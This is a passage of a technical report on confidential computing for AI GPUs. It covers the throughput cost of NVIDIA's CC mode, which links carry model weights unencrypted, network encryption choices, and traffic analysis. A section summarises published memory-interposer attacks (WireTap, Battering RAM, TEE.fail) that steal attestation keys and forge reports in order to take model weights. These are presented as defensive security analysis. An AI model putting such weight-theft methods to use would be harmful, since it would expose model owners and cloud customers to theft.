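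The FP8 run remains unexplained. In Asad and Grunseid's test with CC mode off, a step took 14.5 seconds in FP8 and 13.95 in bf16. This doesn't fit their argument that FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the communication, which therefore takes up more of the step. FP8 training needs extra kernels to convert numbers and choose scaling factors, and these might add a lot of time in CC mode, but no one has published a measurement that tests this.

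Both teams also switched on Intel's TDX together with the GPU's CC mode, so their figures include any slowdown on the host processor.

A team could separate most of these causes by running the same training job three times. The first run would have CC mode off and in-switch arithmetic on, the second would turn off in-switch arithmetic with an NCCL setting, and the third would turn on CC mode. Comparing the first two runs would show the slowdown from losing multicast, and comparing the last two would show the slowdown from everything else. Neither team has published such a comparison.

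### Serving results

Serving a model has two stages. In prefill, the GPUs read the whole prompt at once, and in decode they produce the answer one token at a time. Published throughput losses range from almost nothing to more than half, depending mainly on whether somebody had adapted the serving software to CC mode.

| Team | Model | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B | B300s | Adapted SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
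| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200s | Adapted SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | Adapted SGLang | 2.8% and 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Adapted SGLang | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | Four models of 26 to 35 billion weights | 1 B300 | Unmodified vLLM | 13–28% |
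| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 | 8 B300s | Unmodified vLLM | 30–57% |

NVIDIA advertises that CC mode keeps up to 98% of normal performance, which is close to its best result. Only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests it tested kept 98% or more. The average loss was about 4%, and the time per output token rose by as much as 8.1%. NVIDIA ran the unencrypted baseline without an SGLang option for faster collectives, so the baseline may have been slower than necessary.

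The MiniMax figures are the most reliable in the table. Asad and Grunseid ran each mode five times and took the median, and they repeated the eight-GPU test in a second session. Most of their other serving figures come from single runs, which they found can vary by about two percentage points.

CC mode slows unmodified software most when each step involves little computation. With a single request, it increased the time between Kimi's tokens by 118%. With 32 requests and longer prompts, the increase was 49%, because each step did more arithmetic but had the same delays.

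Light traffic can also hide the slowdown from CC mode. When Yin and Wang sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second, throughput fell by 1.1%, because the server had enough spare time to run more slowly and still keep up. An operator who tests a lightly loaded server could therefore conclude that CC mode barely affects throughput, and then run out of capacity at peak times.

Older tests on single Hopper GPUs found smaller losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of under 10% for Llama 2 7B on an H100 with vLLM, and less with larger batches and longer prompts. Yin and Wang argue that the relative loss grows as GPUs get faster, because computation speeds up but data transfer to and from the host doesn't. The same vLLM setup lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300.

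### What slows a tuned server

Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining loss on adapted software to encrypted all-reduces during prefill. They cite MiniMax on eight GPUs, which lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only about 3% with 2,048-token answers. A longer answer spreads the prefill time over more tokens.

The throughput figures also give the server time used per request. At 1,701 tokens per second, a 256-token answer takes 256 ÷ 1,701 seconds, or 150 ms. In CC mode, the server produced 1,456 tokens per second, so the same answer takes 176 ms. The table repeats this calculation for other lengths.

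| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Throughput lost | Server time added per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 512 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (five runs per mode, two sessions) | 2.8–3.6% | 23–30 ms |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 3.9% | 17 ms |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | None | None detectable |

The added time hardly depends on the length of the answer, which supports the view that encryption barely slows decode. It also doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. A 4,096-token prompt makes the GPUs exchange about four times as much data in prefill as a 1,024-token prompt, so if encrypting that data caused the delay, the delay should have risen to about 100 ms. At 32,768 tokens it should have reached 800 ms, far more than the noise in a single run.

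CC mode therefore seems to add a roughly fixed 25 ms to each request in this configuration. Slower kernel launches are one possible cause. In a CVM with eight GPUs, a launch takes about 31 µs instead of 3.5 µs, so about 900 launches would add 25 ms. Verma and Drean estimate that each step involves hundreds to thousands of launches.

Encrypted traffic may matter more in other configurations. Asad and Grunseid also ran MiniMax on four GPUs with a different mix of parallelism and some of SGLang's optimisations turned off. By the same calculation, the added time rose from 23 ms for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 96 ms for prompts of about 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, which they ran without tensor parallelism, the added time stayed between 15 and 37 ms with no upward trend. They take the contrast as evidence that tensor parallelism causes the growth. This is a reasonable guess, but the two tests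 also used different models and numbers of GPUs.

The tuned results also suggest that software can avoid many of the fixed delays between GPUs, which Verma and Drean consider hard to remove because they come from firmware. With 32 requests and long answers, each MiniMax step took about 12.4 ms, and CC mode added 0.4 to 0.5 ms. At a delay of 10 µs per exchange, that added time would cover about 40 exchanges. A model with two all-reduces per layer would reach that number in 20 layers, and a model of this size almost certainly has more layers than that.

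CC mode doesn't raise the GPUs' power draw, but it can raise the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid report that energy use is unaffected. But with unmodified SGLang and 64 requests, power fell from 687 to 543 W while throughput fell proportionally more, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so the GPU used about 29% more energy per token.

### Software remedies

The first remedy is to use CUDA graphs, so that the program incurs CC mode's launch delay once instead of hundreds of times. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM on one B200 and measured a throughput loss of 48% without graphs and 33% with them. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead.

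Graphs need a fixed sequence of operations, which suits decode better than prefill because prompts vary in length. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang add graphs for parts of prefill. Some programs can't use graphs, such as research tools that stop a model partway through to inspect its internal state, so CC mode still slows them substantially.

The second remedy concerns the copy that brings each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally works as follows:

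1. The GPU finishes a step and chooses the next token for each user.
2. The CPU requests a copy of those tokens and carries on without waiting for them.
3. While the copy is under way, the CPU prepares the next step and launches it, so the GPU stays busy.

In CC mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy in the second step, as it does for other copies. The copy is tiny, but the GPU is idle until the CPU launches the next step. For Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, this wait cut the GPU's utilisation from 74% to 57%.

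Requesting the copy from a separate CPU thread fixes this. That thread still has to wait, but the main thread can prepare the next step. With this change, Asad and Grunseid cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as with CC mode off. In June 2026 they reported that the standard releases of serving software didn't yet include it, so operators should check for it before taking measurements.

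Yin and Wang tried a simpler fix, a vLLM option that stops it from overlapping one step with the next. With CC mode on, the option raised throughput for Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 with CC mode off and the option unused. Using the option with CC mode off lowered throughput to 4,153, so almost all of the remaining gap comes from the scheduling and not from encryption.

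They also wrote a version of the separate-thread fix. With 512 requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unencrypted server. This recovered about half of the loss and brought throughput to 92% of the unencrypted speed. They overstate the result when they describe it as recovering up to 92% of the loss. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test. A similar change on an H200 raised throughput by 6 to 7%.

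Operators can also split the model across fewer GPUs. The number of all-reduces per token stays the same, but each one involves fewer GPUs. A ring of four GPUs needs six steps instead of 14, and each GPU sends 1.5 bytes per byte of the result instead of 1.75. Verma and Drean compared the two splits for Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM.

| Simultaneous requests | Speed kept, split across 4 GPUs | Speed kept, split across 8 GPUs |
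|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 128 | 73% | 68% |

The percentages compare each split with its own speed when CC mode is off, so they don't show which split is faster overall. For MiniMax, Asad and Grunseid found that four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. An operator with eight GPUs could run two copies of the model and serve almost twice as many users. This works only if the model's weights and the working data for every user fit in the memory of four GPUs.

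Two other techniques that help ordinary servers need retesting in CC mode. One is speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but adds communication between the CPU and GPU. According to Verma and Drean, it raised the single-GPU overhead on Blackwell from 21–26% to about 70%.

The other technique frees GPU memory by moving out users' KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the tokens already read so that the model doesn't have to read the conversation again. On a B300, CC mode raised the time to bring the cache back and produce the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off overlapped steps cut this to 413 ms, because the large transfer no longer competed with the small copies at each step. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang cut the time from 1,615 to 544 ms by moving out only the data that the server had used at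 least twice.

Training has had much less attention. It doesn't read back a result for each token, so the separate thread should help little. Larger batches would spread the fixed delays over more arithmetic, and combining small messages, as Lee and colleagues did, would reduce the number of delays. Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 over FP8. Nobody has published a before-and-after test of any of these on a Blackwell server with encrypted NVLink.

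### What remains unmeasured

All these training results come from a single server, while developers train the largest models on thousands. CC mode makes communication between servers harder because, as Asad and Grunseid explain, it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data has to go from the GPU through the bounce buffer to the CPU, across the network to another CPU, and through a second bounce buffer to the other GPU.

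A rough estimate for their 41-billion-weight model shows how much this could slow training. Each of the eight GPUs holds gradients for about 5 billion weights, or 10 GB in bf16. To combine them across many servers with a ring, each GPU sends nearly twice that, about 20 GB. A B200 server's network can carry 50 GB/s in each direction for every GPU, so this takes 0.4 seconds. Through a bounce buffer at 10 GB/s, it would take 2 seconds, on top of a step that lasts about 14 seconds. Software can overlap some of this communication with computation, but Lee and colleagues found that this helped little when every message needed encryption.

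The detour would also affect large serving systems that run prefill and decode on separate servers, since they have to send each user's KV cache across the network. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be difficult in CC mode but didn't test it.

Measurements for 72-GPU racks are also missing. If a Rubin rack's switches can't do arithmetic in confidential mode, its GPUs will send nearly twice as much data in each all-reduce. Rubin GPUs are also faster, so any fixed delays that NVIDIA hasn't shortened will take up a larger share of each step.

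Most serving benchmarks report medians or averages, which can hide a small number of very slow responses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends that future tests also report the slowest 5% and 1% of requests and compare single GPUs with NVLink-connected ones.

No one has measured how TDISP affects training and serving either. *CVM-Store* (2026), an October paper on storage for CVMs, describes TDISP as not yet widely available commercially. TDISP would probably help single-GPU servers most, because on larger servers it wouldn't restore multicast or shorten the delays between GPUs.

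## Where weights still cross boards and cables in plaintext

Some links stay unencrypted even with confidential computing turned on, and the security of others depends on the software the customer sets up. An unencrypted link exposes a model directly only if weights cross it, which depends on what the GPUs are doing.

### Which operations move weights

An inference server that uses tensor parallelism loads the weights once. Asad and Grunseid point out that each GPU receives its shard over PCIe and keeps it in HBM. After that, NVLink carries activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces. Pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds a different group of layers, also moves only activations. However, some serving programs move weights again when they copy busy experts to other GPUs to balance the load.

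Training moves weights constantly if the developers use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a shard of every layer. Take a model with 70 billion weights in bf16 on eight GPUs. The weights take up 140 GB, so each GPU holds 17.5 GB. To run the whole model, each GPU has to receive the other seven shards:

$$140 - 17.5 = 122.5\ \text{GB}$$

This takes 0.14 seconds at Blackwell's one-way NVLink speed of 900 GB/s and 0.27 seconds at Hopper's 450 GB/s.

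The GPUs gather one layer at a time. If the model has 80 layers, they assemble 1.75 GB for each layer, use it, and discard the copies to free memory. They usually gather every layer again for the backward pass, so each GPU receives 245 GB per training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the whole model crosses NVLink about 17,000 times a day.

The table gives the weight traffic for this model in other operations too.

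| Operation | Weights moved | How often | Links used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a model to serve it | 140 GB | At each start | Storage, host memory, PCIe |
| Serving with tensor parallelism | None | Not applicable | NVLink carries activations |
| Fully sharded training | 122.5 GB into each GPU | Usually twice per step | NVLink, plus the network if there are several servers |
| Saving a checkpoint | About 840 GB, including optimiser data | Every few minutes or hours | PCIe, host memory, storage |
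| Updating serving machines | 140 GB per copy of the model | At each new version | Network, host memory, PCIe |
| Offloading to host memory | Whatever doesn't fit in HBM | Each time the GPU needs it | PCIe or a chip-to-chip link |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run. It is larger than the model because it usually includes a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per weight. An attacker who obtains a checkpoint has the complete model in a labelled file and doesn't need to reassemble it from packets.

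Serving machines receive new weights most often in reinforcement learning, where some GPUs generate answers and others train on the graded results. The training GPUs send updated weights to the generating GPUs, sometimes after every training step.

Offloading frees GPU memory by leaving some weights, such as rarely used experts, in host memory. Asad and Grunseid advise against it in CC mode because the encrypted PCIe path is slow. Fetching 17.5 GB at 10 GB/s would take 1.75 seconds.

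### Path by path

| Path | What encrypts it, and in which mode | Where weights are in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to host | Disk or file encryption inside the CVM, if the customer sets it up | Without it, on the disk, the storage network and the host |
| Host processor to its memory | The processor, for a CVM's private memory | In ordinary virtual machines and in unencrypted shared buffers |
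| Host to GPU over PCIe | Software and the GPU's copy engines, in CC mode and Protected PCIe | On the link when both modes are off |
| GPU to HBM | Nothing | Inside the GPU package, in every mode |
| NVLink on Hopper | Nothing in Protected PCIe | On board traces and in switches |
| NVLink on eight-GPU Blackwell servers | NVLE, in multi-GPU CC mode | Possibly in switches |
| NVLink in GB200 and GB300 racks | No documented 72-GPU mode | Presumably on cables and in switches |
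| NVLink in Vera Rubin racks | Encryption claimed by NVIDIA | Possibly in switches |
| Chip-to-chip link, Grace processor | No documented mode | Presumably on the link and in host memory |
| Chip-to-chip link, Vera processor | Encryption reported but not described | Unknown |
| Network between servers | Whatever the operator or customer adds | Without it, on cables, in switches and on the host |

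The storage path is the customer's responsibility. Disks and network cards, like GPUs in CC mode, can reach a CVM's data only through a shared buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, the usual practice is to encrypt the data before it enters the buffer, with LUKS (Linux's disk encryption) for storage and TLS (the protocol that secures websites) for network traffic.

Asad and Grunseid found that Linux's own bounce buffer handled a CVM's disk and network traffic, while NVIDIA's driver used separate buffers for the GPU. The driver encrypts what it puts in its buffers, but Linux only copies the data it is given. If the customer hasn't turned on disk encryption, the hypervisor can read a checkpoint as the CVM saves it.

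Encryption built into the disk doesn't hide the weights from the host, because the disk encrypts data only after the host has handled it. The weights stay protected if the confidential VM reads an encrypted file, decrypts it in private memory with a key it received after attestation, and has CUDA encrypt the weights again for the GPU. Decrypting and re-encrypting a 140 GB model takes about 20 seconds in total on one core, and the VM can split the work across many cores.

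Once the weights are in the CVM's private memory, the processor's own encryption covers them, so a recorder on the memory bus captures ciphertext.

Access controls protect HBM, but the data in it is not encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell's B100 encrypts HBM, but its researchers had no B100 to test, and Verma and Drean's later account contradicts the claim. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX Pro 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, but not for the B200.

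For Hopper, *Confidential LLM Inference* suggests avoiding plaintext NVLink by sending data between GPUs through the host. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that in Protected PCIe mode, CUDA's GPU-to-GPU copies fail if they would have to go through the host, so a program would have to copy the data to the CVM and then separately to the other GPU. At about 10 GB/s, receiving 122.5 GB would take at least 12 seconds instead of 0.27.

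### Links between NVIDIA's own processors and GPUs

In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, weights can also reach the GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a chip-to-chip link from the host processor. It carries 900 GB/s with the Grace processor and 1.8 TB/s with Vera, counting both directions. According to the NVIDIA article that WWT republished, programs on Vera racks can treat the processor's memory and the GPU's HBM as one pool. This makes offloading more attractive, so more weights cross the link.

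The article's comparison of the two processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and supported for Vera. A reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, explains that NVIDIA finalized Grace's design before Arm finished its confidential computing standard.

Another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, seems to contradict this. A user asked whether the lack of support on the GB10, a small Grace Blackwell chip, extended to larger ones such as the GB200, and was told it was specific to the GB10. That answer gives no detail and may refer only to the GPU half of the GB200. The previous thread gives a reason, and NVIDIA's 2026 comparison agrees with it.

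On a GB200 or GB300 rack, customers should assume that the operator can read weights in Grace's memory. Encrypting the chip-to-chip link would prevent a recording device on the board from reading weights in transit, but the host's operating system could still read them in Grace's memory.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that Vera racks will run nearly as fast with encryption as without it. Software encryption couldn't deliver that, because encrypting one direction of the link would occupy about 65 of the processor's 88 cores. Either circuits on the link do the encryption, or NVIDIA treats the link as trusted hardware and leaves it in plaintext. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts every bus, which favours the first explanation, but NVIDIA hasn't published a description of any such circuits.

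### The detour between servers

Large training runs use many servers, usually connected by InfiniBand or by Ethernet using the RoCE v2 protocol. Both support remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes memory on another machine without involving that machine's processor. RoCE v2 puts RDMA messages inside ordinary internet packets so that routers can forward them, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains.

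GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, using a driver component described in NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*. CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, according to NVIDIA's release notes and operations guide. The firewall that blocks the host from protected GPU memory must also block the network card, because the card isn't part of the trusted system.

To send a block of weights to a GPU in another server, the system has to do the following:

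1. A copy engine encrypts the block and writes it to the NVIDIA driver's bounce buffer.
2. A CPU core decrypts it into the CVM's private memory.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts the block again for the network, if the customer has set this up, and copies it to a shared buffer.
4. The network card reads the shared buffer and sends the block to the other server.
5. The other server's card writes the block to a shared buffer, and a CPU core decrypts it into private memory.
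6. A CPU core encrypts the block for the second GPU, whose copy engine fetches and decrypts it.

Weights can leak at step 3. CC mode protects the block as far as the CVM's private memory but doesn't encrypt it for the network. NCCL, which handles most communication between GPUs, doesn't encrypt its network traffic either. A customer who turns on CC mode and starts an ordinary training job on several servers may therefore encrypt NVLink traffic inside each server but send weights over the cables between servers in plaintext.

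### Ways to encrypt the network

Four kinds of encryption are available, and they differ mainly in who holds the keys.

MACsec is an Ethernet standard that encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. The network card encrypts a packet, and the switch at the other end of the cable decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the next cable. MACsec is simple to run at full speed because each device shares keys only with its neighbours, but the data is in plaintext inside every switch.

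IPsec encrypts IP packets from one end of the connection to the other, so the switches in between can't read them. It can run in the network card or in the operating system. Each pair of machines needs its own keys, so a network card in a large cluster may have to store thousands.

Google designed PSP for this situation and published it in 2022. It also encrypts end to end, but the receiving card computes each connection's key from a master key and a number in the packet instead of storing a key for every connection.

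Application-level encryption, such as TLS, happens in the program or its libraries before the data leaves the CVM.

| Method | Keys held by | Can switches read the data? | Can the sending host's software read the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Network cards and switches | Yes | Yes |
| IPsec in the network card | Network cards | No | Yes |
| PSP in the network card | Network cards | No | Yes |
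| IPsec or TLS inside the CVM | CVMs | No | No |

All four protect against somebody who taps a cable. Encryption in the network card doesn't protect against a dishonest host operator, because the data reaches the card in plaintext through a buffer that the hypervisor can read. This encryption also leaves the PCIe link between the host and the card exposed.

These methods add at most about 40 bytes per packet, or 1% for packets carrying 4,096 bytes of data. The nonces need more care, because a network card sending 50 GB/s in packets of that size would use up MACsec's original 32-bit counter in just under six minutes. A later version of the standard has a 64-bit counter, which would last about 48,000 years.

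MACsec, IPsec and PSP work on Ethernet or IP packets, so they don't cover native InfiniBand traffic. On Ethernet, an operator should check that the network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic at full speed, because a card may support encryption only for ordinary connections. Some InfiniBand switches can add up numbers in transit, but like NVSwitch, they can't do this if only the GPUs or CVMs hold the keys.

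Encryption inside the CVM gives the best protection, but the CPU has to do much more work. Each server decrypts what its GPUs send and encrypts it for the network, then does the reverse for what arrives. If eight GPUs each sent and received 50 GB/s, the CPU would have to process

$$8 \times 4 \times 50 = 1{,}600\ \text{GB/s}$$

At 13.9 GB/s per core, that would take 115 cores, but a DGX B200 has only 112. The bounce buffers would limit the speed before the server ran out of cores.

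### Training across thousands of GPUs

Suppose developers shard the same 70-billion-weight model across 1,024 Blackwell GPUs in 128 servers. Each server holds about 1.1 GB of the weights, so it has to receive the other 139 GB over the network for each pass. Each of its eight network cards receives 17.4 GB. NVLink then carries the weights between the GPUs inside the server.

A training step usually needs three exchanges of this size. The first gathers weights for the forward pass, the second gathers them again for the backward pass, and the third combines the gradients, which are the calculated changes to the weights.

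| Path | Speed per GPU | One exchange | Three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect RDMA, CC mode off | 50 GB/s | 0.35 s | 1.0 s |
| Bounce buffers, one context per GPU | 10 GB/s | 1.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Bounce buffers, many contexts per GPU | 34 GB/s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |

Software can overlap these exchanges with computation by gathering the next layer while the GPUs work on the current one. If each step covers four million tokens, the computation takes about 2.6 seconds at the training speed Asad and Grunseid measured. One second of network traffic fits within that time, but 5.2 seconds of traffic would limit training to half speed at most.

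The last row looks more promising, but it uses the B300's best speed for copies to a single GPU, and nobody has shown that eight GPUs can reach it together. Encryption would also take up to 120 core-seconds per step, which is more than a second on a 112-core server even with every core in use. Overlapping copies with computation is also harder in CC mode, because copies meant to run in the background make the program wait.

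Developers can reduce the problem by keeping a full copy of the model on each server and sharding it only across that server's GPUs. The weights then cross NVLink, which Blackwell can encrypt, and the servers exchange only gradients. This needs more memory per GPU. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 140 GB per GPU for this model, which fits in the B200's 183 GB but leaves limited room for activations. Larger models would have to span several servers.

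Each GPU would send about 35 GB of gradients per step, which takes 0.7 seconds at 50 GB/s and 3.5 seconds at 10 GB/s. That is faster than sharding across all the servers, but with one context per GPU, sending the gradients still takes longer than the arithmetic.

Gradients need encryption as well. Someone who knows the starting weights and records every combined gradient could repeat the updates and arrive at the finished model. They would also need the optimiser's settings, but there are few of these and developers often use standard values. The starting weights are secret random numbers if the model is trained from scratch, but anyone can download them if it is a fine-tuned version of a public model.

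On the systems tested so far, developers of large models can turn CC mode off, use GPUDirect RDMA and encrypt traffic between servers in the network cards, but PCIe and NVLink traffic inside each server then stays in plaintext. If they turn CC mode on, Blackwell encrypts the links inside the server, but traffic between servers has to take a slower route without GPUDirect RDMA.

Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to remove this choice. If both the GPU and the network card supported it, a CVM could check the two devices and let them exchange data directly over encrypted PCIe. The card could then encrypt the data for the network with IPsec or PSP at full speed. The card would handle the weights in plaintext, so the customer would have to trust its firmware. Microsoft has demonstrated TDISP with a network device, but not together with a GPU.

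### What sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not when it was sent or, usually, how long it is. PCIe headers can also stay readable. Studying this information is called traffic analysis, and the host's software can do it for data in shared buffers without special equipment.

Gu and colleagues cite two projects, from 2020 and 2021, that reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on memory and PCIe buses. They expect encryption to make such attacks harder but don't claim it will make them impossible.

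Fully sharded training reveals a lot about a model's shape. An eavesdropper on an encrypted network might see 80 bursts of about 1.75 GB in each forward pass and conclude that the model has 80 layers. At two bytes per weight, each layer has 875 million weights. In a standard dense model, a layer of width $w$ has roughly $12w^2$ weights, so

$$w \approx \sqrt{\frac{875{,}000{,}000}{12}} \approx 8{,}500$$

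The estimate is close to 8,192, the usual width for a model of this size. The eavesdropper would also learn how long each step takes and how often the developers save checkpoints, though none of this reveals the value of any weight.

Loading a model reveals less, because a 140 GB transfer could be 70 billion weights at two bytes each or 140 billion at one byte.

During serving, each new token causes a burst of traffic, so an observer can count bursts to find the length of an answer when the server is handling one request. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of data sent to each GPU depends on which experts the tokens are routed to. If some experts specialise in a language or subject, an observer might be able to infer something about what users are asking from the traffic pattern.

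An observer who can't see the size of a small transfer can still learn about it from how long the transfer takes. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 copies that the driver made through the GPU's control processor while a CVM was running. Copies of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but copies of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. They recommend making every copy take the same time or adding random delays. These copies are too small to carry a model's weights.

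NVIDIA closes some of the easier ways to observe a GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that CC mode turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a customer who checks attestation would notice if an operator switched it on.

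These measures don't change the size or timing of messages on a link. Software could hide sizes by padding messages with meaningless data. Padding each 1.75 GB layer to 2 GB would hide its exact size and add 14% to the traffic, but an eavesdropper could still count the layers. Hiding the number of layers would require sending dummy data whenever the link was idle. Training software has little bandwidth to spare for this, especially if its traffic already has to go through bounce buffers.

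## What link encryption does and does not protect against

According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential computing on Blackwell protects a model's weights the entire time they are on the processor, the PCIe link and the NVLink fabric and in GPU memory. The argument behind that claim has five premises:

1. Only the endpoints of a link hold its keys.
2. The endpoints are genuine.
3. Encryption covers every path the weights take.
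4. The software inside the trust boundary doesn't leak the weights.
5. The hardware and software use the cipher correctly.

Someone who taps a wire or controls the host sees only ciphertext if all five conditions are true, but one false condition is enough for an attacker to defeat this protection.

### Who holds the keys

NVSwitch is the main reason to doubt that only the endpoints hold keys. NVIDIA hasn't published whether the switches hold them too, and customers can't attest the program that configures the switches. The PCIe keys are also at risk because software in the CVM encrypts that traffic and keeps the keys in the CVM's memory, where they are only as safe as the processor's memory encryption.

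NVIDIA limits the damage by making the session keys short-lived. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hypervisor can't reach them and that they disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets. A technician who records a month of PCIe traffic and later extracts the GPU's permanent identity key still can't read the recording. The identity key only proves which GPU took part, and both ends have discarded the secret numbers used to derive the session keys. To read the traffic, an attacker has to obtain the session keys while the job is running.

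### Forged attestation

A customer knows that the endpoints are genuine only because the hardware signs attestation reports, and anyone who steals a signing key can forge those reports. In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on the memory of confidential computing servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
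|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Data protected by Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | On Intel, access to SGX memory and a key used in attestation; on AMD, forged attestation reports and lasting backdoors in CVMs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | On Intel, keys for signing SGX and TDX attestation reports; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside a CVM |

SGX is the older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The costs of the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and the Battering RAM results from De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Battering RAM device behaves normally while the server starts up, so the server passes its checks.

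*TEE.fail* matters most for AI servers because it works on DDR5, the memory in current machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts. Earlier research had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, and companies selling confidential computing had cited that cost as a reason not to worry.

None of the three attacks extracted a key from a GPU, but Chuang and colleagues still got around GPU attestation. They used a stolen Intel key to sign reports for a CVM that didn't exist, and presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection. Both applications relied on dstack, a toolkit from Phala, the company where Yin and Wang work.

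The attack works because a GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU is in the right mode somewhere. Intel's attestation service, for example, collects evidence about the CVM and the GPU independently. The customer relies on software in the CVM to confirm that the two are connected, but an attacker who forges the CVM report controls that software.

A thief could steal the weights without running the model. The customer's server would receive two valid attestation reports and release the decryption key, and the thief would decrypt the weights in ordinary memory. Link encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the weights would never reach an encrypted link.

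The thief wouldn't need to touch the customer's server either. According to Chuang and colleagues, a stolen Intel key can sign forged reports on any processor. Someone could buy a server, extract its key in private, and then use the key to impersonate a machine in a cloud company's data centre. Once the key has been extracted, a dishonest operator could carry out the rest of the attack in software.

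### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both said they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice confirms that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, but treats attacks that use physical interposers as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it can't change the memory encryption with a software update.

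Intel and AMD expect the data centre operator to keep interposers out. That is reasonable for a company that runs its own data centre, because it can control who opens the servers. It is much less reassuring to a customer who rents servers and bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator.

Customers have some ways to make forged reports less useful:

- They can accept only particular processors that they know to be in a safe place. A key from a server bought elsewhere then fails the check, but a key from one of the listed processors still passes.
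- They can ask for evidence of location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assurance that a CVM is running in a known data centre. That keeps out strangers but not the data centre's own staff.
- They can tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the processor's signed report, so nobody can swap one without the other.

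Tying the reports together helps against an attacker who has a real CVM and uses somebody else's GPU report, but not against TEE.fail, because an attacker who can sign the outer report can put any GPU report inside it.

Some attestation keys are also vulnerable to attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker can extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP, its current CVM technology. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version so that a chip running old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. An attacker with the root secret can bypass this safeguard. The attack requires running code on the chip's security processor under outdated firmware, and the researchers demonstrated it only on Milan.

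Even a genuine attestation report protects only customers who check it properly. In a survey covered by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation, and 75% reported a shortage of skills.

### Paths and copies

Many current setups leave some paths unencrypted, including Hopper servers with several GPUs and training jobs that span several servers without network encryption. Customers can avoid this for some jobs. A model travels only over encrypted links if it fits in one Blackwell server, loads from an encrypted file and never leaves that server.

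Encrypting NVLink on the serving machines does not protect a backup on an ordinary disk. Companies usually keep several copies of a model, including training checkpoints, copies on serving machines and backups, and a thief can choose the least protected. In its white paper on confidential inference, Anthropic warns that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights, and limits its analysis to the period when the model is running.

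### Leaks from inside the boundary

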